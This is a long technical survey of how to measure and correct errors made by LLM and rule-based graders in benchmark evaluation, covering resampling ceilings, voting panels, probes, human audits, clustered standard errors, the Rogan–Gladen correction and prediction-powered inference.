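Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) first made the ceiling argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using unit tests rather than LLMs as graders. They let models keep trying until a program passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked it with a much larger set of tests. If a weak model's passing programs are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model can never match the strong model's first-attempt accuracy, however many attempts it makes. Several of the weaker models they tested could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

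Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm done by wrong programs. When they weighted the harm of a false acceptance at four times the benefit of a correct answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with no penalty for extra attempts. Models produce passing programs for the easy questions within a few attempts. After that, most new acceptances come from hard questions, where a larger share of accepted programs are wrong.

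Their finding that weak models produce more false acceptances and Iyengar's finding that HumanEval's tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by the weak Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o can both be true. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while they measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and the tests never reject correct programs. At Iyengar's rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The tests miss a larger share of the strong model's errors, but it makes so few that its passing programs are still more likely to be correct.

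Many systems submit the answer with the highest score instead of choosing at random among the accepted ones. The ceiling is then the share of correct answers among those with the highest scores, which can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers. Iyengar tested a score that combines many graders. On MATH-500 maths problems, the top-scoring answer was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for choosing among accepted answers. On GPQA science questions, the top-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, worse than using a single LLM grader's verdicts (46–49%).

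### When extra votes lower the ceiling

An obvious way to raise the ceiling is to have a panel vote on each attempt. Let T₁ be the chance that a single vote accepts a correct attempt and F₁ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. With a majority of k votes, these become Tₖ and Fₖ. The ceiling for a question is

1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p) × (Fₖ/Tₖ)],

so it depends on the votes only through the ratio of false to true acceptances. Iyengar's condition follows directly. Using k votes instead of one lowers the ceiling exactly when

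Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁,

that is, when voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

As with repeated grades from one model, voting makes each answer's more likely verdict even more likely, which can increase false acceptances. In one of Iyengar's examples, each vote accepts 60% of wrong answers with probability 0.75 and the other 40% with probability 0.05. A single vote accepts 47% of wrong answers on average. With very many votes, the first group always passes and the second never does, so the panel accepts 60%. If every vote accepts the same 90% of correct answers, the panel also accepts 90% of them. For a model that is right on 40% of its attempts, the ceiling therefore falls from 56.1% to 50.0%.

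Voting can help even when it increases false acceptances. If each vote accepted any correct answer with probability 0.6 and the wrong answers stayed as they are, a large panel would accept all the correct answers. The ceiling would then rise from 46.0% to 52.6%, even though false acceptances would still rise from 47% to 60%.

Iyengar tested the condition on real grades. Llama-3.1-70B had made 100 attempts at each question, and eight LLM graders had marked every attempt. Each vote came from one of the eight, chosen at random. Going from one vote to nine had the following effects:

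| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | up 5% (from 50.7% to 53.4%) | down 25% |
| Acceptance of correct answers | up 3% (from 93.1% to 95.5%) | up 7% |
| Average ceiling | 71.7% and 71.8%, practically equal | up from 56.9% to 63.8% |
| Questions where the ceiling moved | fell on 61% | rose on 86% |
| Change in correct submissions | between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +1.2 points with 4 attempts, +3.3 with 16, +4.8 with 64 |

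Voting did not help on MATH-500 because many wrong answers fooled most of the graders. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of the eight graders, compared with about 15% if the graders had erred independently at the same average rate. A majority vote approves such answers more reliably than a single grader does. On GPQA, a wrong answer more often fooled only a minority of the graders, so the others could outvote them.

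Predicting the gain on GPQA accurately required results for individual questions. Iyengar's formula predicted a gain of 10.0 points with 64 attempts when it used the graders' average error rates, about twice the actual gain, and 4.6 points when it used each question's own rates. The graders accepted both right and wrong answers at different rates on hard questions than on easy ones, and the averages don't reflect this difference.

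Votes also use money that could pay for more attempts. When the budget was fixed and a vote cost the same as an attempt, one vote scored within 0.1 points of the best possible choice on MATH-500, and nine votes scored 1.7 points below it. On GPQA, one vote fell 2.6 points short and nine votes fell 3.8 points short. Some extra votes were worth buying there, but nine was never the best number at any budget tested.

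### When a panel is worth its cost

The case for a panel is strongest when an evaluator doesn't know which grader is best for the task, or when graders fail in unrelated ways. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) gives an example of unrelated failure, in which 13 open-weight models scored answers on several qualities. The software recorded zeros when it couldn't read a grader's output, which happened with the smallest grader on a third of one dataset. The other graders can compensate for such a fault if the method of combining scores limits the influence of an outlier. When Acharya and colleagues replaced 30% of the scores with random extremes, the typical error for three small graders was about 1.45 points with plain averaging and 1.18 with a type of median. A majority vote on right-or-wrong verdicts already limits a broken grader's influence to one vote.

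Three graders seem to be enough for most purposes. In Acharya and colleagues' tests, adding a fourth made little difference. Kohli's panels of three had 1.69 effective votes on average, over three-quarters of the number from all nine graders. If a small labelled sample shows that one grader performs much better than the others, using it alone is cheaper and may well be more accurate than using a panel.

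A panel's benefit for repeated-attempt scores is harder to judge from these studies. Kohli's study and the one by Scarinci and colleagues had one answer to grade per item, so their results concern errors shared across graders, not errors repeated across attempts at the same question. Voting reduces repeated errors only if the graders disagree about the question. It can't correct errors caused by a faulty reference answer that every grader was given, and a plausible wrong answer that most graders accept will pass every time the tested model repeats it.

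Suppose the reference answer repeats the tested model's mistake on 3% of questions, so every grader accepts every wrong attempt there. On the other questions, each grader accepts 10% of wrong attempts, with errors that are independent across graders and attempts. For eight wrong attempts per question, a majority of three changes the results as follows:

| | One grader | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
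| False acceptance rate | 12.7% | 5.7% |
| Correlation between errors on two attempts at a question | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Effective number of grades out of eight | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Chance that at least one of the eight passes | 58% | 23% |

The panel more than halves the false acceptance rate and greatly improves pass@8. But the remaining errors are more clustered, because voting removes scattered errors but not those caused by faulty references. The variance that grading errors add to average accuracy therefore falls by only about 11%. Even an unlimited number of such graders would accept every wrong attempt on that 3% of questions, and because their votes would be unanimous, the evaluator would have no reason to check those questions.

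## Finding errors that repeat

Comparing grades won't reveal an error that a grader repeats every time or that a whole panel shares, because the grades will agree. Finding these errors requires answers whose correctness is known independently of the grader. An evaluator can construct such answers or have people label real ones.

### Probes: answers built to be right or wrong

A *probe* is an edited answer whose correct grade follows from the edit. For example, if the reference answer is 1/2, then 0.5 must be right and 3/2 must be wrong, so nobody has to grade either one by hand.

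*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), the study of rewritten reference answers that Gupta and Joshi cite, tested four rule-based checkers this way. Xin took 4,990 reference answers to maths questions, including 2,000 invented to cover rare forms such as sets and intervals, and applied 43 kinds of edit, producing 307,420 verdicts. A rejection is false if the edit preserves the answer's value, and an acceptance is false if the edit changes it, for example by adding 1. For edits such as adding a unit, the right verdict depends on what the checker claims to handle, and Xin didn't count verdicts on those edits as errors.

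The results for edits that preserve the value were:

| Checker | Accepted | Accepted, when it returned a verdict | Failures due to spaces or punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math text comparison | 95.2% | 95.2% | 50.3% |
| Text, then number, then algebra | 87.3% | 100% | 17.5% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 79.9% | 93.0% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 53.8% | 74.1% |

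Both Math-Verify settings accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction when a full stop followed it. The checker in the second row rejected no correct answers but crashed or timed out on 12.7% of them. An evaluator who counted these failures as rejections would misdiagnose the fault.

The same checker allows a relative error of 0.01%, so it rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was above 10,000. Its false acceptance rate on these probes averaged 16.0%, but the rate for each question was either 0% or 100%.

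Probes show which features cause errors, but not how often real answers have those features. The acceptance rates also depend on the mix of probes. Without the invented answers, the text comparison's rate falls from 95.2% to 87.8%, slightly below the second checker's 88.3%.

Probes also don't measure clustering. Suppose a model answers every question correctly but ends 10% of its answers with a full stop, and the checker rejects all of those. If the full stops occur at random, pass@10 is almost 100% and pass^10 is 35%. If they appear on every attempt at 10% of the questions, both scores are 90%. The probe result is the same in both cases, so the evaluator also has to check how the full stops are distributed across the model's real attempts.

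Whoever writes a checker may overlook the same cases when writing probes to test it. *VerifierBench* (2026) has AI agents write checking programs and tests those programs on hidden cases. One program had to confirm that an order contained three office items, but its list of office items left out headphones. It rejected all nine correct cases, which contained a keyboard, headphones and a chair. A second program for the same task also left out headphones, as did one for a related task with the same order history. Probes from a second source, such as real correct answers by other models, are more likely to expose such omissions.

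### Probes for LLM graders

It is harder to prove what an edit does to an answer written in prose. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, a system that generates probes automatically, set three conditions before a failed probe counts against a grader. For an edit that changes "12.5 metres per second" to "45 km/h", they would be:

1. The kind of edit suits the grader's task. Changing units should not matter to a grader of correctness, though it might to a grader of style.
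2. The new text really contains the intended change, and doesn't say 54 km/h by mistake.
3. The expected verdict holds for this particular question. It would not if the question asked for metres per second.

These checks matter because many apparent failures are false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) used edits of this kind to test models on language tasks rather than grading. Of the 967 apparent failures examined by hand, 62% were real faults. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, human reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 agent records that a language model had altered to break a rule.

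Ludwick and Hsiao use LLMs for the three checks, which makes the probes cheap but allows for shared mistakes. Some evidence suggests the probes are useful anyway. On faithfulness to a source text, their ranking of 11 LLM graders was close to the ranking from human-labelled data (a rank correlation of 0.85, against 0.10 for the older harness). Chen and colleagues avoided the risk by having people check their edits, which cost more.

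### Human audits with several attempts per question

An audit of real answers avoids the question of whether the probes are realistic. In the usual design, a person labels a random sample of answers, and the evaluator compares the labels with the grades. If the sample contains only one attempt per question, the evaluator can measure the error rate but not how much errors cluster within questions.

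Suppose one grader has an independent 20% chance of accepting each wrong attempt, while another accepts every wrong attempt on a fifth of the questions and none on the rest. If a person audits either grader by labelling one wrong attempt at each of 50 questions, they would find about 10 false acceptances, and the count would vary equally from audit to audit. Labelling a second wrong attempt at each question would distinguish the graders, because the first would accept both attempts on about 2 questions and the second on about 10.

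A small audit can give a rough estimate of the correlation. Suppose people have labelled four wrong attempts at each of 20 questions, with these results:

| False acceptances out of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 12 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The calculation is:

1. There are 16 false acceptances among 80 wrong attempts, so f = 0.20.
2. Four attempts form six pairs, so there are 120 pairs in all. Both attempts are false acceptances in 14 of them: one pair from each question with two errors and six from each question with four. The share is 14/120, or 0.117.
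3. Independent errors would give a share of 0.20², or 0.04.
4. The correlation is the excess divided by the variance of one error: (0.117 − 0.04) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.48.

Eight grades of wrong attempts at one question would then provide about as much information as 1.8 independent grades. The analysis-of-variance formula that Xin used on 24,998 groups of attempts gives a correlation of 0.50 here, which is nearly the same.

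The estimate is very uncertain because it depends mostly on the two questions with four false acceptances. Without them it would be 0.06. If the evaluator resamples the 20 questions to get an error margin, about one resample in eight will contain neither of those two. Xin reported only answer types with at least 100 groups, because estimates from fewer were unstable. An audit of 20 questions can reveal a serious problem but can't rule one out.

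With a fixed number of labels, it is better to cover more questions than to label every attempt at a few questions. For 80 labels and a correlation near 0.5, the best number is about three attempts per question, according to the standard approximation for continuous measurements. Two or four are nearly as good, and eight is clearly worse. The evaluator doesn't know beforehand which attempts are wrong, so people should label a few random attempts at each sampled question. The evaluator can then calculate the correlation separately for wrong and right attempts. If many attempts at a question give the same short final answer, a person can label them all at once.

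*BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, comes close to this design. Two reviewers labelled five answers to each of 11 subquestions, and the LLM grader's most common error was false acceptance. But the five answers to each subquestion came from five different models, so the data can't show how errors repeat across one model's attempts. Eleven subquestions would also be too few.

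Human reviewers can also repeat mistakes. A reviewer who misreads a question may mislabel every attempt at it, and the grader will then appear to repeat an error. The two *BLUEX v2* reviewers disagreed on 5.5% of their labels. A second person should therefore check any question on which the audit finds several errors.

### Choosing accepted and rejected answers

*Edit Recommendation* (2026), which tests whether models can predict a user's next editing request, sampled 50 answers its LLM grader had accepted and 50 it had rejected. A reviewer labeled them without seeing the grades, so the grades couldn't influence the labels, and agreed with the grader on 93 of the 100.

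Sampling equal numbers of accepted and rejected attempts ensures that the audit covers both kinds of error, but the raw error counts can be misleading. Suppose a grader accepts 900 of 1,000 attempts, and the audit finds 2 errors among 50 accepted attempts and 10 among 50 rejected ones. Scaled to all 1,000 attempts, this gives an estimated 36 false acceptances and 20 false rejections. The grader therefore accepted 36 of 116 wrong attempts, a false acceptance rate of 31%, and rejected 20 of 884 correct ones, a false rejection rate of 2.3%.

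Whether reviewers find more errors among rejected or accepted answers depends on the grader. In the legal benchmark *Beyond Case Law*, people judged 28% of the rejected answers to be correct but only 1.4% of the accepted ones to be wrong. Labeling fifty answers from each group would have revealed about 14 errors among the rejected answers and perhaps one among the accepted. A small pilot that samples both groups can show where further labels will be most useful.

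Reviewers should also write down why each grade was wrong, because each recurring reason suggests a new probe. For *CompassVerifier* (2025), experts checked 5,000 samples and recorded the reasons for failures. Grouping similar reasons gave more than 20 recurring types of error, including rejections over strict formatting.

### Questions with very few accepted attempts

Sampling accepted answers at random is inefficient if false acceptances are concentrated on a few questions. The formula in *Mining or Synthesis?* explains why independent ones collect on questions that the model rarely passes. For a grader that makes no false rejections, the derivation is:

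1. If the model is right on a share p of attempts, the grader accepts a share q = p + (1 − p)f.
2. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is (1 − p)f / q.
3. Rearranging the first equation gives 1 − p = (1 − q) / (1 − f).
4. Substituting this into the second gives f(1 − q) / [q(1 − f)].

The result rises as the acceptance rate q falls. If the grader accepts one attempt in N, setting q = 1/N gives the earlier formula, (N − 1)f / (1 − f).

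One acceptance in N attempts is a noisy estimate of q, however. The paper also averages over every possible value of p, treating them all as equally likely beforehand. That average simplifies to Nf / (1 + Nf). With f = 5%, the chance that a question's only accepted answer is wrong is:

| Attempts (N) | Taking q = 1/N exactly | Averaging over p |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 9% |
| 4 | 16% | 17% |
| 8 | 37% | 29% |
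| 16 | 79% | 44% |

To test this, the researchers had Qwen3-8B answer maths problems up to eight times each, and a rule-based checker compared its final answers with the reference answers. Three mathematicians with PhDs then examined 100 accepted responses from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group a response came from. They judged 28% to be false acceptances when the checker first accepted a response within two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. The difference between 28% and 49% is about three standard errors, so the trend is unlikely to be chance.

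The levels need more caution, because matching the 28% would require a false acceptance rate of about 19%, which seems too high for a program that compares final answers. The reviewers may have failed responses that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. The paper counts such lucky guesses as false acceptances, and one of its examples breaks down into random words before ending with roughly the right number. An evaluator who grades only final answers would count these responses as correct.

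The benefit of targeting depends on the errors being independent. In the earlier 100-question example, with 5% error rates and ten attempts per question, the grader makes about 25 false acceptances among 500 accepted answers. An audit of every accepted answer on questions with only one or two acceptances would give:

| Correlation | Accepted answers to read | False acceptances found, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
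| 0 | 23 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

For comparison, reading 23 random accepted answers would find about one false acceptance. The targeted audit works very well for scattered errors but is nearly useless for repeated ones, so the evaluator also needs a random sample from questions with full marks. If that sample contains many false acceptances and the targeted audit finds few, the errors are probably clustered.

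### Rejected answers and families of related questions

The easiest way to find repeated false rejections is to compare similar questions. The final benchmark in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 136 families, each with four simple questions that differ only in details such as names or layout. Eighteen models attempted every question six times, and an LLM grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared their answers with a reference answer or rubric.

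Before scoring, an audit removed 115 of the 251 families that had passed a test of whether people could solve them. The reasons included ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, variants that changed the task and problems with the grader. One likely cause of the high number is the rule that a question was included only if at least one model failed it. This rule selects hard questions, but also questions with wrong reference answers, because correct answers to those are marked wrong.

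Comparing the questions within a family helps locate suspicious ones. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 rejections in 108 attempts. The other three questions together had 11 rejections in 324 attempts. A manual check had found the question and its reference answer sound, so Kelly and colleagues treat the failures as a real weakness that the models share. A wrong reference answer would have produced the same pattern, so somebody still has to read any question that stands out. The comparison can also miss a fault that affects the whole family, such as a grader that rejects a format all four answers use, because the models then seem to lack the skill.

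Kelly and colleagues also audited rejected answers. Another LLM, Claude Fable 5.2, read one rejected answer from each of the 1,492 combinations of a question and a model that had at least one. Extrapolated to all 5,552 rejected answers, the results imply that about 3% were possibly correct. That is 0.3% of all attempts, which suggests that false rejections were rare.

Reading one response per combination has the same drawback as labelling one attempt per question. The extrapolation assumes that a model's other rejected answers to that question failed for the same reason. This assumption matters for the benchmark's main score, which is the chance that four attempts at each of a family's four questions all pass. If each of the roughly 167 answers that make up 3% of rejections were the only rejection in its family, correcting them would raise the average score by about 4.5 percentage points.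 If they instead came in groups of six, covering every attempt at a question, and their families had no other rejections, the increase would be about 1.1 points. The audit can't distinguish these cases. It also covered only rejected answers, so it provides no estimate of false acceptances.

### Using another LLM as the auditor

An LLM auditor can read thousands of answers, but it will miss the errors it shares with the grader. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), LLM graders agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, yet the graders shared about two-thirds of their errors. An auditor that shares two-thirds of a grader's errors can find at most a third of them. If the auditor and grader in the audit by Kelly and colleagues shared that many errors, the true share of false rejections would be about 9% instead of 3%. Nobody has measured how many errors those two models share.

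The maths study provides a more direct comparison. In the three groups where the mathematicians found 28%, 35% and 49% false acceptances, one LLM auditor found 12%, 18% and 24%, and another found 7%, 10% and 13%. Both detected the upward trend but found only about a quarter to a half as many false acceptances as the mathematicians, even though both models were instructed to fail unsound reasoning. Both are older open-weight models, and a current one might do better.

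A second auditing model can make the same mistakes as the first. Gemini 4 Carbon assigned the same cause as Claude Fable 5.2 to 84% of the failures in *Humanity's First Exam*, but the two could agree on a wrong explanation, just as all nine graders in Kohli's panel were sometimes wrong together. A program such as Fetanat's syntax check may complement the first auditor better than another model would, because it fails in different ways.

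LLM auditors are more useful for deciding which answers people should read. In *CulturalRiddles*, people disagreed more often on answers where the LLM graders disagreed, so those answers deserve careful review. People also need to read a random sample of the answers on which the grader and auditor agree, because shared errors appear only there. If a sample of 60 contains no errors, the error rate among all the answers on which they agree could still be as high as 5% (at 95% confidence). The 60 answers should come from different questions, since several attempts at the same question would provide less information.

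## Error bars and corrections for clustered errors

Clustered grading errors make a score less precise than it would be if the errors were independent, so the score needs wider error bars. The score may also be biased, which wider error bars don't fix. A biased score needs a correction based on human labels, and this usually widens the error bars further.

### Clustered standard errors

Suppose a grader accepts 500 of the 1,000 attempts in the 100-question benchmark. If the grades were independent, the standard error of average accuracy would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would be 46.9% to 53.1%.

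That interval is much too narrow, because attempts at the same question tend to get the same grade. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the grades for each question first and then treating each question as one observation:

standard error = standard deviation of the question scores / √(number of questions).

If grading errors have a correlation of 0.5, the question scores in this benchmark have a standard deviation of about 0.48. The standard error is then 4.8 points and the interval is 40.6% to 59.4%, three times as wide as the naive one. Calculating the standard error from the spread of the question scores requires no labels and no estimate of the correlation, since the spread already reflects the correlation. Most of the extra width comes from the tested model rather than the grader, because the model solves each question either always or never. Even a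 perfect grader would give a standard error of 5.0 points.

A group can also contain more than one question. Miller's general formula for a *clustered standard error* takes the variance for independent scores and adds a term for every pair of scores in the same group. The term is positive when both scores lie on the same side of the mean. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the one that assumes independent scores. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same maths questions in several languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

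More attempts narrow the interval only up to a point. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates answer noise, which comes from sampling answers and shrinks with extra attempts, from question noise, which comes from sampling questions and does not. A wrong reference answer is the same for every attempt at a question, so its effect is part of the question noise. When two models answer the same questions, much of the question noise cancels out of the difference between their scores. Wang found that on MATH-500 the answer noise in such comparisons was about twice the remaining question noise, so extra attempts can help a good deal.

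### Resampling whole questions

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by recalculating a score on many random versions of the same data. For clustered grades, the steps are:

1. Draw 100 questions at random from the benchmark's 100, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all ten grades for each question drawn.
3. Recalculate the score.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

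The same procedure works for average accuracy, pass@k, pass^k and differences between models. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proves that these intervals become accurate as the number of independent questions grows, whatever the dependence within each question. Resampling individual grades instead would break up the groups and produce the naive interval again.

Sometimes only the overall rate is available. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports some rates for 670 responses to 52 prompts. Because the researchers hadn't kept the individual verdicts, they calculated the interval as if there were only 52 observations, which makes it about 3.6 times as wide as an interval based on 670.

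Human audits need the same correction, and they usually cover few questions. In the earlier audit of four wrong attempts at each of 20 questions, the grader accepted 16 of 80, and the correlation was 0.48. Those 80 labels are equivalent to about 33 independent ones. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, recommends reducing this number further when there are few groups, which here gives about 29. With that reduction, the 95% interval for the false acceptance rate is 9% to 38%, compared with 13% to 30% if the evaluator treats the labels as independent. In Anglin's simulations with 20 groups of about 30 texts, resampling whole groups gave intervals that contained the true value 91.7% of the time. Also resampling the texts within each group raised this to 94.7%.

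Neither method corrects for a bias that affects every sample equally, because both estimate how much the graded score would vary with new questions, and such a bias doesn't add to that variation. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) gives an example from face recognition. The software estimated how often Japan's prime minister appeared in news footage, but it missed 18% of the appearances. Even with error bars that allowed for clustering within broadcasts, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true share only about 20% of the time. More footage would have made the intervals narrower around the wrong value.

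### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Correcting a bias requires the grader's error rates. Let A be the true average accuracy, f the false acceptance rate and t the *true acceptance rate*, which is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. As before, the expected share of accepted answers is

q = At + (1 − A)f = f + A(t − f).

Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by t − f gives

A = (q − f) / (t − f).

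Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If a grader with f = 20% and t = 90% accepts 62% of answers, the corrected accuracy is (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 60%, which is 2 points below the uncorrected score. If the same grader accepts 34% of answers on a harder benchmark, the corrected accuracy is 20%, which is 14 points below the uncorrected score.

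The formula itself still holds when errors are clustered, because clustering doesn't change the expected average accuracy. But clustering does make q, f and t less certain, and the variance of the corrected score depends on all three:

[Var(q) + (1 − A)² Var(f) + A² Var(t)] / (t − f)².

The correction divides by t − f, so it can be very unstable when t and f are close. For a grader with t = 90% and f = 20%, dividing by 0.7 increases the standard error by 43%. For a grader with t = 60% and f = 50%, dividing by 0.1 makes the standard error ten times as large.

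With few labels, the corrected result can be meaningless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the two error rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected results for that dataset were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an LLM grader found no defects, although people confirmed 23. The correction formula then gives a defect rate of zero or less, whatever the error rates.

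Another risk is using error rates measured on a different model's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on multiple-choice questions. In biology, one LLM grader had a t − f of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. In one case, applying one model's rates to both made the better model appear clearly worse. Kim and colleagues likewise advise measuring error rates for each pair of model and grader.

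### Uncertainty in the two error rates

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, carry this uncertainty into a pass-or-fail decision. Their method tests whether a model's true failure rate is below a limit, with about a 5% risk of approving a model that is exactly at the limit. Suppose the limit is 25%, the grader has the same error rates as before, and the evaluator has 10,000 graded answers and 100 human labels, 25 for wrong answers and 75 for right ones. The calculation is:

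1. A model that fails exactly 25% of the time would have 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10% = 27.5% of its answers rejected.
2. Sampling error in the 10,000 grades requires a margin of 0.7 points. Including the uncertainty in the two error rates increases the margin to 5.4 points.
3. The model therefore passes only if the grader rejects fewer than 22.1% of its answers.

A model would need a true failure rate of about 17% to have an even chance of passing. Nearly all of the margin comes from having only 100 human labels, so more LLM grades would hardly reduce it. Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when the grades are worth using. This grader doesn't meet it, so a test using only the human labels would be slightly more likely to approve a good model.

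Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the accuracy and both error rates together by *maximum likelihood*, which finds the values that make the observed data most probable. In the notation used here, a labelled answer that is right and accepted contributes the probability At, and an unlabelled accepted answer contributes At + (1 − A)f. The method also restricts each error rate to a range based on the labels. For example, if the grader accepted 4 of 20 labelled wrong answers, it would consider only false acceptance rates between 13% and 33%.

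These limits keep the estimate from drifting to implausible values when labels are scarce, but they can introduce some bias. Mean squared error fell by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that also let the error rates vary with the grader's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%.

Both methods assume independent answers, so several attempts per question would make the margin too small and the range for the error rates too narrow. Replacing the label and grade counts with effective sample sizes is a reasonable approximation. Resampling whole questions and repeating the entire correction each time is more general. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples whole papers to get the observed rate but draws the grader's error rates as if its 164 labelled pairs were independent.

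### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects the average without estimating the two error rates separately. It subtracts the grader's average error on a random labelled sample from the average grade on all the answers:

corrected score = average grade − average of (grade − human label).

Suppose the grader accepts 62% of all answers. In a labelled sample of 200, it accepts 124 and people accept 120, so it overestimates accuracy by 2 points and the corrected score is 60%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the grades less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

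Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. The table shows results for both methods on a benchmark of 100 questions with ten attempts each. The 200 labels cover four attempts at each of 50 other questions. The model always solves 60% of questions and never solves the rest. The clustered column uses an assumed correlation of 0.48 between grading errors.

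| Method | 95% interval if answers were independent | 95% interval with clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8 points | ±16 points |
| Human labels alone | ±7 points | ±14 points |
| PPI | ±6 points | ±12 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±5 points | ±10 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than using only the labels. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven LLM graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences. The uncorrected score in this example has a bias of only 2 points, so it would usually be closer to the truth than any of the four estimates, though the evaluator can't know the bias is that small without labels.

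Unlike PPI, Rogan–Gladen doesn't need the labelled sample to have the same proportion of right answers as the benchmark. If people label mostly easy questions, for example, the sample will contain too few false acceptances and PPI's correction will be too small. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested another method with the same weakness as PPI. When the proportions differed, that method's estimates were off by up to 14 points, while Rogan–Gladen's bias stayed below 1 point.

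Ordinary PPI++ also assumes independent answers. In the television study by Broska and Howes, prediction errors had a correlation of 0.50 within broadcasts, and the standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 25–54% of the time. Intervals from a version that treats each broadcast as a group contained it 93–95% of the time in all but one setting, which had few labelled broadcasts. With 5% of frames labelled, labelling whole broadcasts nearly doubled the typical error compared with spreading the labels over many broadcasts.

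### How a correction can make pass@k worse

To correct pass@k for grading errors, an evaluator needs to know how often the grader accepts at least one attempt at a question the model never solves, and how often it does so for a question the model solves at least once. Calculating these question-level rates from single-attempt error rates requires assuming independent errors, an assumption that clustered errors violate.

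Under that assumption, the 5% error rates in the 100-question benchmark would let 40.1% of the unsolved questions and practically all of the solved ones pass. At a correlation of 0.5, the observed pass@10 is 56.6%. The "correction" then gives

(0.566 − 0.401) / (1 − 0.401) = 0.275,

or about 28%, when the true value is 50%. The uncorrected score was 7 points too high, and the corrected one is 22 points too low.

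Pass^10 moves the other way. Under independence, a question the model always solves would get ten acceptances only 59.9% of the time, so the evaluator divides the observed score by 0.599. The results, in per cent, are:

| Actual correlation | Pass@10 observed | Pass@10 "corrected" | Pass^10 observed | Pass^10 "corrected" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1 | 50.0 | 29.9 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | 56.6 | 27.5 | 43.4 | 72.5 |
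| 1 | 50.0 | 16.5 | 50.0 | 83.5 |

The values in the last two rows are impossible, because a model can't succeed on all ten attempts more often than it succeeds on at least one. An evaluator who corrected only pass@10 wouldn't see this contradiction.

*Catching One in Five* warns against combining an error rate measured on one kind of unit with an observed rate measured on another, though its own rough correction had to do this. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) treats a grader's verdicts on repeated answers as independent because each one comes from a fresh conversation. That is reasonable for a single task with its own error rates, but not with average rates from many tasks, because the grader can repeat the same mistake in a fresh conversation. In model training, Gupta and Joshi report that one type of correction failed even with the true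 error rates when the wrong labels followed the model's own errors.

### What a valid correction needs

The most reliable approach is to have people label all ten attempts at a random sample of questions, which shows whether each question truly passes. In the 100-question benchmark at a correlation of 0.5, they would find on average that the grader accepts at least one attempt at 13.8% of unsolved questions and 99.4% of solved ones. With these rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects the measured score of 56.6% to (0.566 − 0.138) / (0.994 − 0.138), or 50%, which is the true score.

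PPI can use the same labels. Suppose the grader passes 57 of the 100 questions, and people label another 30. The grader passes 17 of those 30 and the people pass 15, so the grader's pass rate is 6.7 points too high on the labeled questions. The corrected pass@10 is 57% − 6.7%, or about 50%, with a rough 95% interval of 37% to 64%. The interval is wide because it depends on only two misgraded questions, but it requires no assumption about how errors cluster.

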